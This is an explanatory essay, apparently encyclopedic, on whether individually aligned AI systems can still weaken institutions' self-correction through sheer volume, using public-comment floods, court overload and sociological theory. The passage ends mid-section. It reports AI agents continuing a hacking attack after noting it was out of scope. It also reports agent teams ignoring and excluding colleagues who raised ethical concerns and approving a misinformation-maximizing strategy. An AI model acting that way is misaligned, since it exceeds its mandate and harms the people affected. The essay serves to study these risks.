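# Can Aligned AI Systems Still Destabilize Social Institutions?

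## What the question asks: aligned systems, institutions and functions

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Developers mostly test for it one system at a time, by checking whether a model tells the truth, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Some computer scientists and legal scholars argue that these tests miss a kind of harm. Courts, markets, scientific journals and public agencies have to deal with whatever people send them, and AI systems that each serve their users well might, in large numbers, leave those institutions less able to notice and correct their own mistakes. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about government and public debate. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) goes much further and calls current AI systems "a death sentence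 for civic institutions".

### A consultation with a million comments

Suppose an environmental agency publishes a draft rule on wood-burning stoves and invites the public to comment. A million people ask their AI assistants to help them reply. Each assistant asks its user a few questions, looks up the draft and writes a polite, truthful page about how the rule would affect that household. Each user reads the page, agrees with it and sends it. Reading every comment, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours. That is a year of full-time work for roughly forty people, and the agency has six people to do it. The staff therefore read only a sample, which doesn't include a letter from a heating engineer who noticed that the draft's emission limit rests on a faulty test method.

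No single comment causes the problem, and a tester who examined any one of the million exchanges would find a person exercising a legal right with competent help. The case adapts an example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who contrast one toxic output, which better training could fix, with a million rule-abiding submissions that together exceed what an agency can process. They argue that public administration has always relied on friction, meaning the time, money or effort needed to use an institution's channels. Friction kept the number of comments near what human staff could read, although hardly anyone designed it for that purpose.

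Under American law, the agency cannot simply count the letters. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, take comments, and answer every significant one when it issues the final rule, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both once handled public comments in federal jobs, add in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require agencies to consider volume. The substance of the distinct arguments matters instead, and in very large dockets only a few comments contain arguments that could improve the rule. A million letters therefore cannot replace the engineer's one letter, and they make it harder for the agency to find.

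Agencies have coped with floods of comments before because older letter-writing campaigns sent the same text repeatedly. According to Brookings' *robotic rulemaking*, agencies have software that groups comments by similarity, and more varied comments will strain it. An AI assistant that tailors each letter to its user does what the user wants, but it also removes the repetition that agencies relied on.

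A million comments would be extraordinary, since Marcum and Paine find that American dockets rarely reach six figures. But similar, smaller cases have occurred. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand on government services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. These include surges in responses to consultations on environmental impact in Germany, local plans in the United Kingdom and energy strategy in Japan. Most of the 84 involve ordinary people acting in good faith. In the German and Japanese consultations, the authorities dismissed responses in batches, much as the stove agency does. But Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. Their method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, and some of the rising trends began before ChatGPT came out.

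An obvious reply is that the agency should use AI too, as some agencies already do. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use a generative tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. A tally of stances would miss the engineer's letter, which is valuable for its argument. A better tool might find the letter, and then the million comments would do little harm and might well improve the rule. Lee points out that agencies must legally show reasoned decision-making but generally cannot explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that any sorting tool determines whose views get a hearing, so its mistakes matter a good deal. Neither point shows that sorting must fail. The stove case assumes that the public's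 capacity to write grows faster than the agency's capacity to read, which may not remain true.

### Alignment, institution, function, self-correction

**Per-model alignment** means that a single AI system behaves as its users and developers intend, within stated principles. Those intentions and principles have to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Großmann (2026) explains why in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If a harmful outcome is itself proof of misalignment, almost any bad consequence can be called "unintended" after the fact, and the word no longer describes anything testable. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time.

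If "aligned" meant "good for society in the long run", aligned systems could never damage an institution, and the answer to the question would be no by definition. The narrower definition avoids this problem, but its boundary is unclear. For example, a developer could write concern for public channels into a model's principles, and an assistant trained on them might suggest that a hundred neighbours sign one letter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that the risks they describe persist even when models share human values as well as follow instructions. They mostly assert the part about shared values, and it is less secure than the part about following instructions.

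An **institution** is a lasting set of roles and rules that organizes some part of social life, such as courts, markets or science. The stove consultation is a small example, with officials, commenters, a deadline and a duty to reply. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe governing institutions as a loop. People submit votes, comments and lawsuits; officials and judges handle them by set procedures; and the decisions go back to the public, who can contest them and adjust what they submit next. Hartzog and Silbey stress that institutions must adapt as well as stay stable. On either account, an institution can lose something important even while its offices stay open and its procedures keep running.

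It would have lost a **function**, meaning an effect of an institution on which some larger social arrangement depends. (This is separate from functionalism, the theory of mind that defines mental states by their causal roles.) One function of a consultation is to reveal defects in an agency's draft that its own staff could not see. Stove makers, householders and the courts all rely on the rule being workable.

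An institution may not perform the function that people credit it with. Japan's government is concerned about a surge in public comments, some of them apparently written by AI, according to a Citizens' Nuclear Information Center report described by Arab News. The report also says that comments had only a superficial influence on final policies, because officials settle matters informally with stakeholders during drafting. If that is right, AI-written comments could do little harm to the consultation's power to correct drafts, because it had little to begin with. They might still damage something else, such as the public's sense of having had a say. Anyone who claims that AI has damaged an institution needs to name the function that was damaged and show that the institution performed it before.

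**Self-correction** is an institution's regular way of finding its errors and acting on them. For example, a tenant loses a case because the judge overlooked a clause in the lease, and an appeal court reads the clause and reverses the decision. A bakery charges too much for its rye bread, has loaves left at closing time and lowers the price. A laboratory repeats a published experiment, fails to get the same result and reports this, and other researchers stop building on the original.

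*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes peer review, the checking of papers by other experts before publication, as a way of rationing limited attention. When submissions grow faster than the capacity to review them, the quality of review can get worse while journals keep publishing as before. Errors would then last longer without any visible breakdown.

### The question and a check for answering it

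AI can clearly harm institutions. It is harder to tell whether AI systems can weaken an institution's ability to correct itself when each system passes every test applied to it alone. This question excludes three more familiar problems: misuse, loss of control and plain error.

Misuse means that a person uses a tool for a dishonest purpose. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, an air regulator in southern California, grew suspicious of a batch of emailed comments and contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Planning Magazine reports that only five answered, and three of them had sent nothing. The agency did not establish that AI wrote the emails. Either way, it is wrong to use people's names without their consent, and the remedy is to verify who is writing.

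Verifying that commenters are human would do little for the stove agency. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Higgins, would have agencies check, as far as possible, whether a human submitted each comment. The stove owners would pass, since each pressed "send". The bill would also have agencies label mass comments, which it defines as organized submissions of identical or substantively identical text. That label would not fit the stove owners' letters, because they differ and nobody organized them. Many of the letters might fall into a separate category for comments whose substance comes mainly from software, but the bill lets each agency decide what to do with those.

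Loss of control occurs when a system does something that neither its users nor its developers wanted. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. AI agents continued an attack after one of them had noted that it was outside the intended scope of the task. METR called this a "misalignment incident", and it fits the definition above. Error is more ordinary. For example, a model invents a court case, and a party who trusts it cites the case in a filing. Both problems lie in the behaviour of particular systems, and better systems would reduce them.

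To separate these problems from the one at issue, we can ask whether the harm would persist if every output were accurate, honest and wanted by its user. The harm from the false names, the unauthorized attack and the invented citation would not. But even if every stove letter were flawless, the agency still could not read them all. This is an **alignment-independent failure**, one that would occur however well each AI system were aligned. Hartzog and Silbey believe that most of the damage they describe is of this kind. As Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* summarizes their view, AI usually does the harm while working as intended.

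Real cases are seldom so easy to classify. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals in disputes over requests for environmental information. It no longer accepts them by email, after receiving AI-written material that was partly inaccurate or irrelevant, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Correcting the mistakes would not have resolved every complaint, because officials also objected to the length of the appeals, and one warned that staff were "at risk of missing something". Some of that length was presumably padding that a better assistant would have cut, and some may have been legitimate argument, but the published correspondence does not show how much there was of each. One official also said the office had not yet seen many such appeals, so the case only weakly supports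 the idea of an alignment-independent failure.

As the Irish example suggests, applying the check involves estimation. Nobody can rerun events with perfect AI, so one has to imagine them without the faulty part and judge what is left. A "yes" also doesn't settle whether society is worse off overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that aligned systems that know their users' preferences could represent people in public deliberation and lawmaking that those people lack the capacity to deal with themselves. Many of the stove owners would never have written without help. The same help that overwhelms the agency lets them take part, and any remedy that makes comments harder to send would reduce that participation.

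Judging that an institution has failed while it is still operating requires an account of what it did for the rest of society and how it could stop doing it. Sociologists such as Robert Merton, Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann built theories of such functions and how they can fail. Critics have long objected that nobody can check claims about functions, and that such claims favour existing arrangements.

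## How functionalist and systems theories explain institutional order

Functionalist sociologists explain an institution by what it contributes to the society around it. In the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer compared institutions to the organs of a body, and Émile Durkheim asked what holds a society together once its members do very different jobs. Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton made this approach the leading one in mid-twentieth-century American sociology. Systems theorists, among them Niklas Luhmann in Germany and the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch, compared institutions to self-regulating machines and communication networks. Because these writers disagree about what an institution consists of, they also disagree about how one breaks down.

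### Parsons and the four problems of every society

Parsons held that every lasting society has to solve four problems. It must get resources from its surroundings and turn them into things people can use (adaptation), and it must choose common goals and organize people to pursue them (goal attainment). It must also keep its parts from working against one another (integration) and pass on the values and habits that keep people performing their roles (pattern maintenance). In a modern society, the economy mostly handles adaptation, and government handles goal attainment. Courts and shared rules of conduct provide much of the integration, while families, schools and churches handle pattern maintenance. The scheme also applies to individual institutions. A court needs a budget, a procedure for reaching decisions, some way to keep its judges consistent with each other, and a supply of new lawyers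 who accept its standards.

In this account, order rests on roles. People who deal with each other repeatedly come to expect certain behaviour, and these expectations harden into roles such as judge, buyer or reviewer. Upbringing and training teach people their roles, and sanctions ranging from gossip to prison keep their behaviour roughly in line. Parsons thought tension was normal and that people usually coped with it by renegotiating their roles bit by bit. Order broke down, in his view, when conditions changed too fast for that and old roles dissolved before new ones had formed.

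Machine-written text could contribute to such a breakdown by taking over the work through which people learn a role. A trainee lawyer who drafts forty leases and has most of them sent back learns what can go wrong in a lease. If an AI assistant drafts all forty correctly, the clients get better leases but the trainee learns less. Ten years later, the courts may have fewer people who can spot a bad argument, even though every draft was sound. Law firms could prevent this by training people another way. But pattern maintenance is slow, so the damage would appear long after the drafts were approved.

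Parsons described another danger in a 1963 essay on influence, which compared persuasion to money. People take an engineer's word without asking for proof, much as they take a banknote without asking for gold. When people with standing make more claims than they can back up, their word loses value, which Parsons called inflation. AI could add to this inflation by producing expert-sounding claims with nothing behind them, but that would be a fault in the AI. Accurate outputs would largely remove this harm because the claims would have backing, but they would not prevent the loss of training.

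### Merton on effects that nobody intended

Merton distrusted theories of whole societies and asked the narrower question of what a particular practice does, and for whom. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, a chapter first published in 1949, Merton (1957) complains that sociologists kept confusing people's reasons for doing something with its effects. A **manifest function** is an intended effect that helps some specified unit, such as a person, a group or a society, to adapt. A **latent function** is a helpful effect that people neither intended nor recognized.

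The best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not produce rain, and an observer who asks only whether it achieves its purpose will dismiss it as superstition. But it regularly brings together the scattered members of the group, and Merton suggests that this strengthens their sense of belonging. Criminal punishment also has an effect beyond its purpose, which concerns the criminal. Merton quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead's observation that hostility to lawbreakers unites everyone else.

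Merton argued that researchers who study only manifest functions let practical people set their questions. An employer who introduces a new wage plan wants to know whether output rose, but a sociologist should also ask how the plan affected the trade union. Developers test AI models much as the employer judges the wage plan, by specifying what an assistant should do and checking whether it does it. In the stove consultation, friction had the latent function of limiting the number of letters. Nobody writes such a function into a specification, so developers don't test for it, and an assistant that works exactly as intended can remove it.

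Merton called an effect a **dysfunction** if it made the unit being studied less able to adapt. The same practice may be functional for some people and dysfunctional for others. For example, the effort of writing to an agency limits its officials' workload, but it also keeps out people with little time or schooling. Merton wanted sociologists to work out the net balance of such effects instead of assuming it was positive.

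Deflem (2018) summarizes three assumptions that earlier functionalists often made and Merton rejected: that existing customs benefit society as a whole (functional unity), that every custom has some positive function (universal functionalism), and that existing institutions are necessary for society to keep going (indispensability). Merton did not assume the opposite of each. *Sociocultural Systems* explains that he treated functional unity, for example, as at most an empirical question, and research on a particular society might support or contradict it.

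The attack on indispensability matters most for AI because it means that a different arrangement, which Merton called a **functional alternative**, might do the same job. If letters that take little effort to write end the old limit on volume, the agency could use software to group the arguments, or it could question a randomly chosen panel of stove owners. In Merton's terms, an institution breaks down only when no alternative takes over a lost function soon enough. The timing may be difficult because somebody has to design the alternative and pay for it, and people rarely look for a substitute for a function they didn't know existed.

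### Luhmann's separate systems

Luhmann, who studied under Parsons for a year, proposed that society consists only of communications, and that people and computers belong to its environment, as *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) summarizes his theory. The idea is easier to accept for a court judgment than for a chat between friends. A judgment's legal force depends on the statutes and earlier judgments it cites, not on the judge's private thoughts, and later judgments will cite it in turn. Similarly, a payment enables the recipient to make further payments, and a scientific paper supplies findings for the next paper. Luhmann called this self-reproduction autopoiesis, a term from biology.

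Modern society has several such chains of communication, and Luhmann called the division between them **functional differentiation**. Each system has its own basic distinction, or code: legal or illegal in law, payment or non-payment in the economy, true or false in science. Further rules, which Luhmann called programmes, determine which side of the code applies. These include statutes and precedents in law, and theories and methods in science. When a tanker spills chemicals into a river, a court has to decide who is liable, an insurer what to pay, and a chemist what the chemicals do to fish. The amount the insurer pays does not affect whether the chemist's finding is true.

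Luhmann concluded that no system can pass information directly to another. Systems affect each other at **structural couplings**, points where events in one regularly provoke a response in another. Keenan and Sokol give the example of a contract. A lawyer reads it as obligations and an accountant reads it as payments, so a missed payment can become a legal matter without either adopting the other's way of thinking.

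A system of this kind can break down when another code overrides its own, as when a litigant buys a verdict. Luhmann added in a 1986 book about environmental problems that a system may also respond too little to its surroundings, or so much that the response disrupts it. AI could make the second problem more likely in courts. Most people who lose a few pounds to an overcharge don't claim, because a claim would cost them more than they could recover. If an AI assistant can write a correct claim in one minute, each overcharge becomes a possible case. The court's code has no category for claims that are valid but too small to bother with, so legislators or judges would have to create a rule for them. Until they did, the court could fall so far behind that its judgments no longer affected how firms set their charges, even if every claim was correct.

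Responding too little to the outside world is harder to notice, because papers can go on citing papers, and judgments citing judgments, while fewer new observations come in. Luhmann thought that communication depends on human minds for these observations, since texts cannot perceive anything. If machines write more of the texts, chains of citation could grow longer while drawing less on observation of the world.

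### Communication without understanding

Machines may not be able to take part in these chains at all. On the usual view, communication succeeds when the receiver ends up with some of what the sender had in mind. Esposito (2025) argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms do not understand the content they process. If so, the usual view implies that they have nothing to communicate.

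Esposito uses Luhmann's concept of communication to avoid this conclusion. Readers of an article never have access to its author's thoughts. They use the text to form their own thoughts, which depend on their history and interests, and the communication succeeds if they can do that. An algorithm can therefore be a partner in communication as long as people can use what it produces. In Esposito's account, translation programs became good when programmers stopped trying to teach them grammar and let them look for regularities in huge collections of multilingual text. Programs now translate from Chinese although neither they nor their programmers know the language. These programs still rely on human intelligence, because people produce the training data, tune the system and give feedback on the results. Esposito's *Artificial Communication?* (2017) had already argued that algorithms work better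 when they reproduce the ability to communicate rather than the way people think.

Keenan and Sokol build on both Luhmann and Esposito, yet they write that technology does not communicate. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since they also write that individuals do not communicate. In their version of the theory, people and computers are both outside the social system, which consists only of communication. Either way, a machine-written text counts as communication once somebody responds to it and others respond to that response.

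People dispute whether current models understand what they write, but the answer makes little difference to institutions. A clerk has to register a correctly drafted appeal whoever or whatever drafted it, and the judge who reads it will form a view of the case. Machine-written pages therefore add to the court's reading.

Esposito also points out that an algorithm cannot perceive the world on its own. This fits Luhmann's worry about observation. The heating engineer in the stove consultation knew from working with stoves that the test method was faulty. An assistant could help the engineer explain the fault, but it could not have found it by rewording other people's letters. The point is weaker for AI agents that run laboratory equipment or read live sensor data, because they bring in new observations. The concern therefore depends on whether machine-written text contains something that a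 person or instrument has newly found out.

### Easton and Deutsch: institutions as feedback loops

Easton started from political decisions. *David Easton's Political Theory*, a critical review of his main books, describes how he compared a political system to a huge factory. Demands and support go in, and binding decisions come out. People react to the decisions by changing what they ask for or how much they support the authorities. Officials learn of these reactions and make further decisions. A thermostat also works by feedback, but someone else sets its target temperature, whereas people in a political system can change its goals if the old ones no longer suit the conditions.

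Such a loop can fail through what Easton called demand input overload. Officials may face too many demands to process (volume stress) or demands that take too long to process (content stress). They then cannot make enough decisions to keep the support of the people they depend on. This can happen even if they have the will and the resources to meet every demand, given time.

Most political systems avoid overload because most wants never become demands. Social norms discourage people from raising some matters at all. Gatekeepers, such as party organizers and leaders of interest groups, choose which wants to voice, and others combine or drop demands on the way to a decision. In *An Approach to the Analysis of Political System*, a Russian translation of a 1957 article, Easton (2015) asks what skills people need, and which channels they must have access to, before their demand becomes a political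 issue. An AI assistant supplies the skills and finds the channel. The million stove owners already had opinions about stoves, but once they had assistants, each opinion reached the agency as a separate demand, without a trade association or a local councillor first combining it with others.

Easton did not think overload was usually fatal. The review suggests that he saw division among a system's members as the most basic cause of failed decisions, and he thought political systems were remarkably able to adapt. For example, they can expand their channels, which for an agency might mean hiring staff or buying better software. But his standard for survival was low. In his terms, a political system persists as long as it makes decisions for the society and gets most people to accept them as binding. An agency could do both for years while its rules got worse.

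Deutsch paid more attention to whether the decisions were any good. *The Nerves of Government* (1963) begins from the Greek origin of the word "government", which refers to steering a ship. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, used the book as the basis for a model of the U.S. Congress and quotes its account of what good steering depends on:

- **Load** is how far and how fast the target moves.
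- **Lag** is the time between receiving information about the target and acting on it.
- **Gain** is how much each correction changes the system's behaviour.
- **Lead** is how far ahead the system can accurately predict the target's position.

A government's chances improve with more lead and worsen with more load or lag. More gain helps up to a point, after which the government is likely to overshoot.

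A city that sets its housing subsidy according to local rents shows how AI could affect load, lag, gain and lead in Deutsch's theory. If landlords' AI assistants adjust rents within days of every new rule, the load rises. If tenants' assistants send so many well-argued letters that the yearly review takes eighteen months, the lag rises. The city might respond by letting software adjust the subsidy every week to match the latest complaints, and the gain could then be so high that the subsidy swings up and down. But AI could also forecast rents, which would increase the lead. Deutsch's theory therefore identifies what one would have to measure to find out whether AI makes government worse, but does not predict that it will.

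Deutsch also defined a system's **learning capacity** by comparing its uncommitted resources with the responses that a new problem requires. Overload can use up these resources even when the system still finds the information it needs. If all six officials at the stove agency spend the year sorting letters, one of them may well find the engineer's, but nobody would be free to design a new test method.

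### A simple model of uncorrected errors

One way to make self-correction easier to reason about is to count the errors that an institution has made and not yet put right. None of the theorists above proposed the model that follows. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are imaginary:

E(t+1) = E(t) + a − min(k, rE(t))

Here E is the stock of uncorrected errors, and t counts periods, such as months. The errors are the institution's own, such as wrong judgments or false findings in journals, not mistakes in AI outputs. Each period, the institution makes *a* new errors and detects a share *r* of the existing stock. The "min" means that it corrects all the errors it detects, up to its capacity *k*.

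Suppose a court system makes 80 wrong decisions a month (*a*), detects half of its uncorrected errors each month (*r*) and can correct up to 100 a month (*k*). Starting from zero, the number of uncorrected errors rises to 80, then 120, 140 and 150, and eventually settles at 160. At that level, the court detects and corrects 80 errors a month, as many as it makes. As long as *a* stays below *k*, the number of uncorrected errors always settles at *a* divided by *r*.

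| New errors (a) | Capacity (k) | Share detected (r) | Stock settles at | Corrections per month in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.5 | 160 | 80 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.2 | 400 | 80 |
| 110 | 100 | 0.5 | grows without limit | 100 |

If the share detected falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the stock settles at 400 and an average error lasts five months instead of two. Corrections drop at first, then climb back to 80 a month as the stock grows. Someone who counted successful appeals before the change and several years later would find the same number, although two and a half times as many wrong decisions were standing.

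If new errors rise to 110 a month, more than the court can correct, the stock of uncorrected errors grows by at least 10 every month, even though appeal judges are busier than ever, making 100 corrections a month. The change from safe to unsafe is abrupt. With half the errors detected, the stock settles at 198 if there are 99 new errors a month, but never settles if there are 101. Recovery is slow. Fifty months at 110 new errors a month would raise the stock from 160 to 685, and if new errors then fell back to 80 a month, the court would need about 25 months to get the stock below 200.

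Accurate AI could push a court over this limit. Suppose judges hear 1,000 cases a month and get 8% of them wrong, which makes 80 errors. AI assistants then help another 375 people a month bring sound claims. The judges are as careful as before, but 8% of 1,375 cases is 110 errors. The stock of wrong judgments now grows indefinitely, even though no assistant has made a mistake. However, 345 of the 375 new claimants get a correct decision they would otherwise have gone without, so a growing stock of errors does not prove that people are worse off.

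AI can act on the other quantities too. Accurate but routine appeals could take up the time of the judges who correct errors, which would lower *k*. In markets, buyers may find it harder to tell good products from bad ones, and in science, reviewers may share the same blind spots. Both would lower *r*. AI could equally help. If it raised the court's capacity to 120, the court could handle 110 new errors a month, and the stock of errors would settle at 220.

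The model treats errors as independent, which is probably too optimistic. In Luhmann's chains, judges rely on earlier judgments and scientists on earlier papers, so an uncorrected error can lead to others. Suppose that every month one in twenty uncorrected errors causes a new one, on top of the original 80. If half the errors are detected, the number of uncorrected errors still settles, at about 178. If only a fifth are detected, it keeps growing, because at 500 uncorrected errors the court is making 105 new ones a month and can correct only 100.

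## Why aligning each system does not settle how they behave together

In the court example, AI assistants helped 375 more people a month bring sound claims, and the stock of wrong judgments grew even though no assistant made a mistake. Whether those assistants were aligned depends on whose goals they should serve. A claimant wants to win, a developer wants its assistant to follow certain principles, and everyone who relies on the courts wants judgments to be right. The claim that aligned systems can damage an institution is strong if alignment means serving the claimant, weaker if it means following the developer's principles, and close to a contradiction if it means serving everyone who relies on the courts.

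### Whose goals count

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) say that a system has **direct alignment** if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It has **social alignment** if its goals are consistent with society's, including the welfare of everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

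In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, but it also makes politics more polarized. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because his instructions left out something he cared about. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software is the same in both cases, so examining it alone wouldn't show which failure had occurred.

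Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they note that these may be different parties. For a commercial assistant, they usually are different. The user makes a request, but the developer has already decided what the assistant will and won't do. The developer's principles are therefore a third possible target for alignment, between the user's wishes and the interests of society.

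One meaning of alignment is that a system does what its user wants. A stove owner wants the agency to read her letter, and her wish has nothing to do with how many letters the officials already have. An assistant can satisfy that wish completely and still add to the number of letters they have to read. If alignment means only this, it would be surprising if aligned systems never damaged an institution.

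Developers' principles typically rule out deception and help with serious crimes, and they could rule out more. Korinek and Balwit's account of surveillance suggests why the relevant rule may be missing. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments watched only a few important targets, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced the labour needed, which left a gap in the law. Similarly, nobody needed a rule about how many truthful letters one household may send to an agency when each letter took an evening to write. Developers who base their principles on existing law and custom will inherit such gaps. The claim is weaker here, though, because developers can fill a gap once they know about it.

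Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark for serving everyone's interests, which they call ideal social alignment. Society ranks all the available choices, and the system follows the ranking. If such systems could also foresee the results of their choices, they would not wreck a court that society wanted to keep. But Korinek and Balwit think the benchmark is unattainable, partly because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that no general method of combining people's rankings yields a complete and consistent ranking for society unless one person dictates it.

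They therefore adopt a weaker but more practical standard. A system counts as socially aligned if it respects the choices on which society broadly agrees, such as saving lives, and on other matters it has no instructions to follow. Two companies' AI systems can both be socially aligned even if they compete fiercely and harm each other's owners, because society permits competition. Two neighbours competing for an official's attention are in much the same position. A socially aligned assistant could still add to a flood of letters if society had not yet agreed whether such letters are acceptable.

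### Calling a system misaligned after the fact

If every system that helped to damage an institution counts as misaligned, then whether a system is aligned depends on consequences that nobody may have foreseen. Großmann, who compared this kind of hindsight with negligence law, gives the example of an AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system was aligned by the standards of what people knew and wanted then. But if Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences, decades after it had done its work. It is also unclear how long one would have to wait before reaching a final judgment.

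If a system counts as aligned only when it causes no harm, then aligned systems cannot cause harm by definition, and a developer cannot tell whether a model is aligned before releasing it. Defining alignment as mere obedience to the user is the opposite mistake, because it makes harm by aligned systems too easy to show.

Even a system that tried to judge its actions by their consequences would often lack the facts it needed. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help could contribute to a weapon. An assistant that drafts a letter to an agency faces a more ordinary version of this problem, because the letter's effect depends on how many others arrive before the deadline.

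### Four letters instead of one

Some properties of parts carry over to the whole, but others don't. If every letter an assistant writes is honest, the whole pile is honest, but even if every letter is short, the pile may take a year to read. A developer who checks the letters one at a time can therefore vouch for the honesty of the pile without knowing whether anybody will be able to read it all.

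Suppose that an agency has time to read 400 letters and chooses them at random. Five hundred people send one each, so each letter has a 0.80 chance of being among those the agency reads. Then one person asks an assistant for four letters, each about a different part of the draft rule and all of them accurate. The agency now has 503 letters, and the chance that it reads at least one of the four is

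1 − (103/503 × 102/502 × 101/501 × 100/500) ≈ 0.998

Everyone else's chance falls from 0.800 to 0.795, which nobody would notice. But everyone else has an assistant too. If all 500 people send four letters, the agency gets 2,000 and still reads only 400. Each person's chance of having at least one letter read then falls to about 0.59, and anyone who goes back to sending a single letter has a chance of only 0.20.

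| A person sends | Everyone else sends one | Everyone else sends four |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Four letters | 0.998 | 0.59 |

Sending four letters is better than sending one in both columns, yet everyone would prefer all sending one to all sending four. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People also have a reason to send more than four, because a fifth letter would raise a person's chance from 0.59 to about 0.67 if the others stayed at four. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes over-submission as a congestion game. People who share a limited resource, here officials' attention, each gain by using more of it, which slows the channel down for everyone.

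The agency also hears from fewer people. It hears from 400 when everybody sends one letter but only about 295 when everybody sends four, because about a quarter of the letters it reads come from people it has already heard from. The heating engineer may fare worse than average. If only one of the engineer's four letters deals with the faulty test method, the chance that the agency reads that letter drops from 0.80 to 0.20.

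The harm has limits. Even if everyone sent a hundred letters, each person's chance of having at least one read would be about 0.55, if sorting the larger pile took no time away from reading. The agency could also end the dilemma by reading one letter per person, which is easy if people give their real names, so real agencies aren't necessarily stuck. But an assistant cannot fix the problem by behaving well on its own. If it refused on principle to send more than one letter, it would cut its user's chance from 0.59 to 0.20 and leave everyone else's almost unchanged.

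### An experiment with teams of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. Most of them work at Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to follow a published constitution. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", which are teams of agents that run on the same model, have different roles and work towards a common goal.

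Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, and Shen and colleagues based them on conduct that American federal agencies had penalized. In one, a regional bank wants a bigger market share and higher profit margins, goals that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

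An AI grader scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using ethics criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. For the software, the researchers compared the number of views with the share of false stories recommended, and the cost per patient with the share of sepsis cases missed.

With the model Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents at business but worse at ethics. The single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on the ethics scale. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earned full marks for ethics, but it was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing what kind of system had written them. They also rated the single agents' proposals higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams'. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, and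 their scores agreed only moderately with the AI grader's.

Transcripts suggest how it arose. A manager agent split up the task, and an agent assigned only a financial projection did not consider whom the plan might hurt. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but others ignored these agents and then left them out of later messages. In one of the news runs, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved the proposal even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

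The gap varies by model and task. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical disadvantage on proposals shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the scale from 0 to 1. It nearly disappeared in the sepsis task but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the GPT models they tried. Großmann concludes from this and similar studies that alignment "does not compose", but admits that none of them showed the single agents to be perfectly aligned to begin with. The single agents in this study scored 0.72, which suggests that they were not. Teamwork may have amplified a weakness that each agent already had.

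The experiment also differs from the stove consultation, where every letter was harmless, because the finished proposals were themselves unethical. A developer could discover this by testing the team as if it were one product, as Shen and colleagues recommend. Their results are good evidence that testing each member of a team separately is not enough, but they do not show an institution failing while every output is sound.

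Großmann describes a case that comes closer, from research on predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A program sends more officers to a district with a lot of recorded crime. Because there are more officers, they record more crime, and the program sends even more officers. This feedback loop can run out of control even if the officers accurately observe the crime rate wherever they go.

### More software flaws than people can fix

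Reports of security flaws are a real case where individual AI outputs can be plainly useful. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to look for flaws in important software. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code, and small teams often maintain it, some in their spare time. Almost everyone welcomes a valid report, because the sender wants the flaw fixed, the maintainers want to know about it, and users are safer once it is gone.

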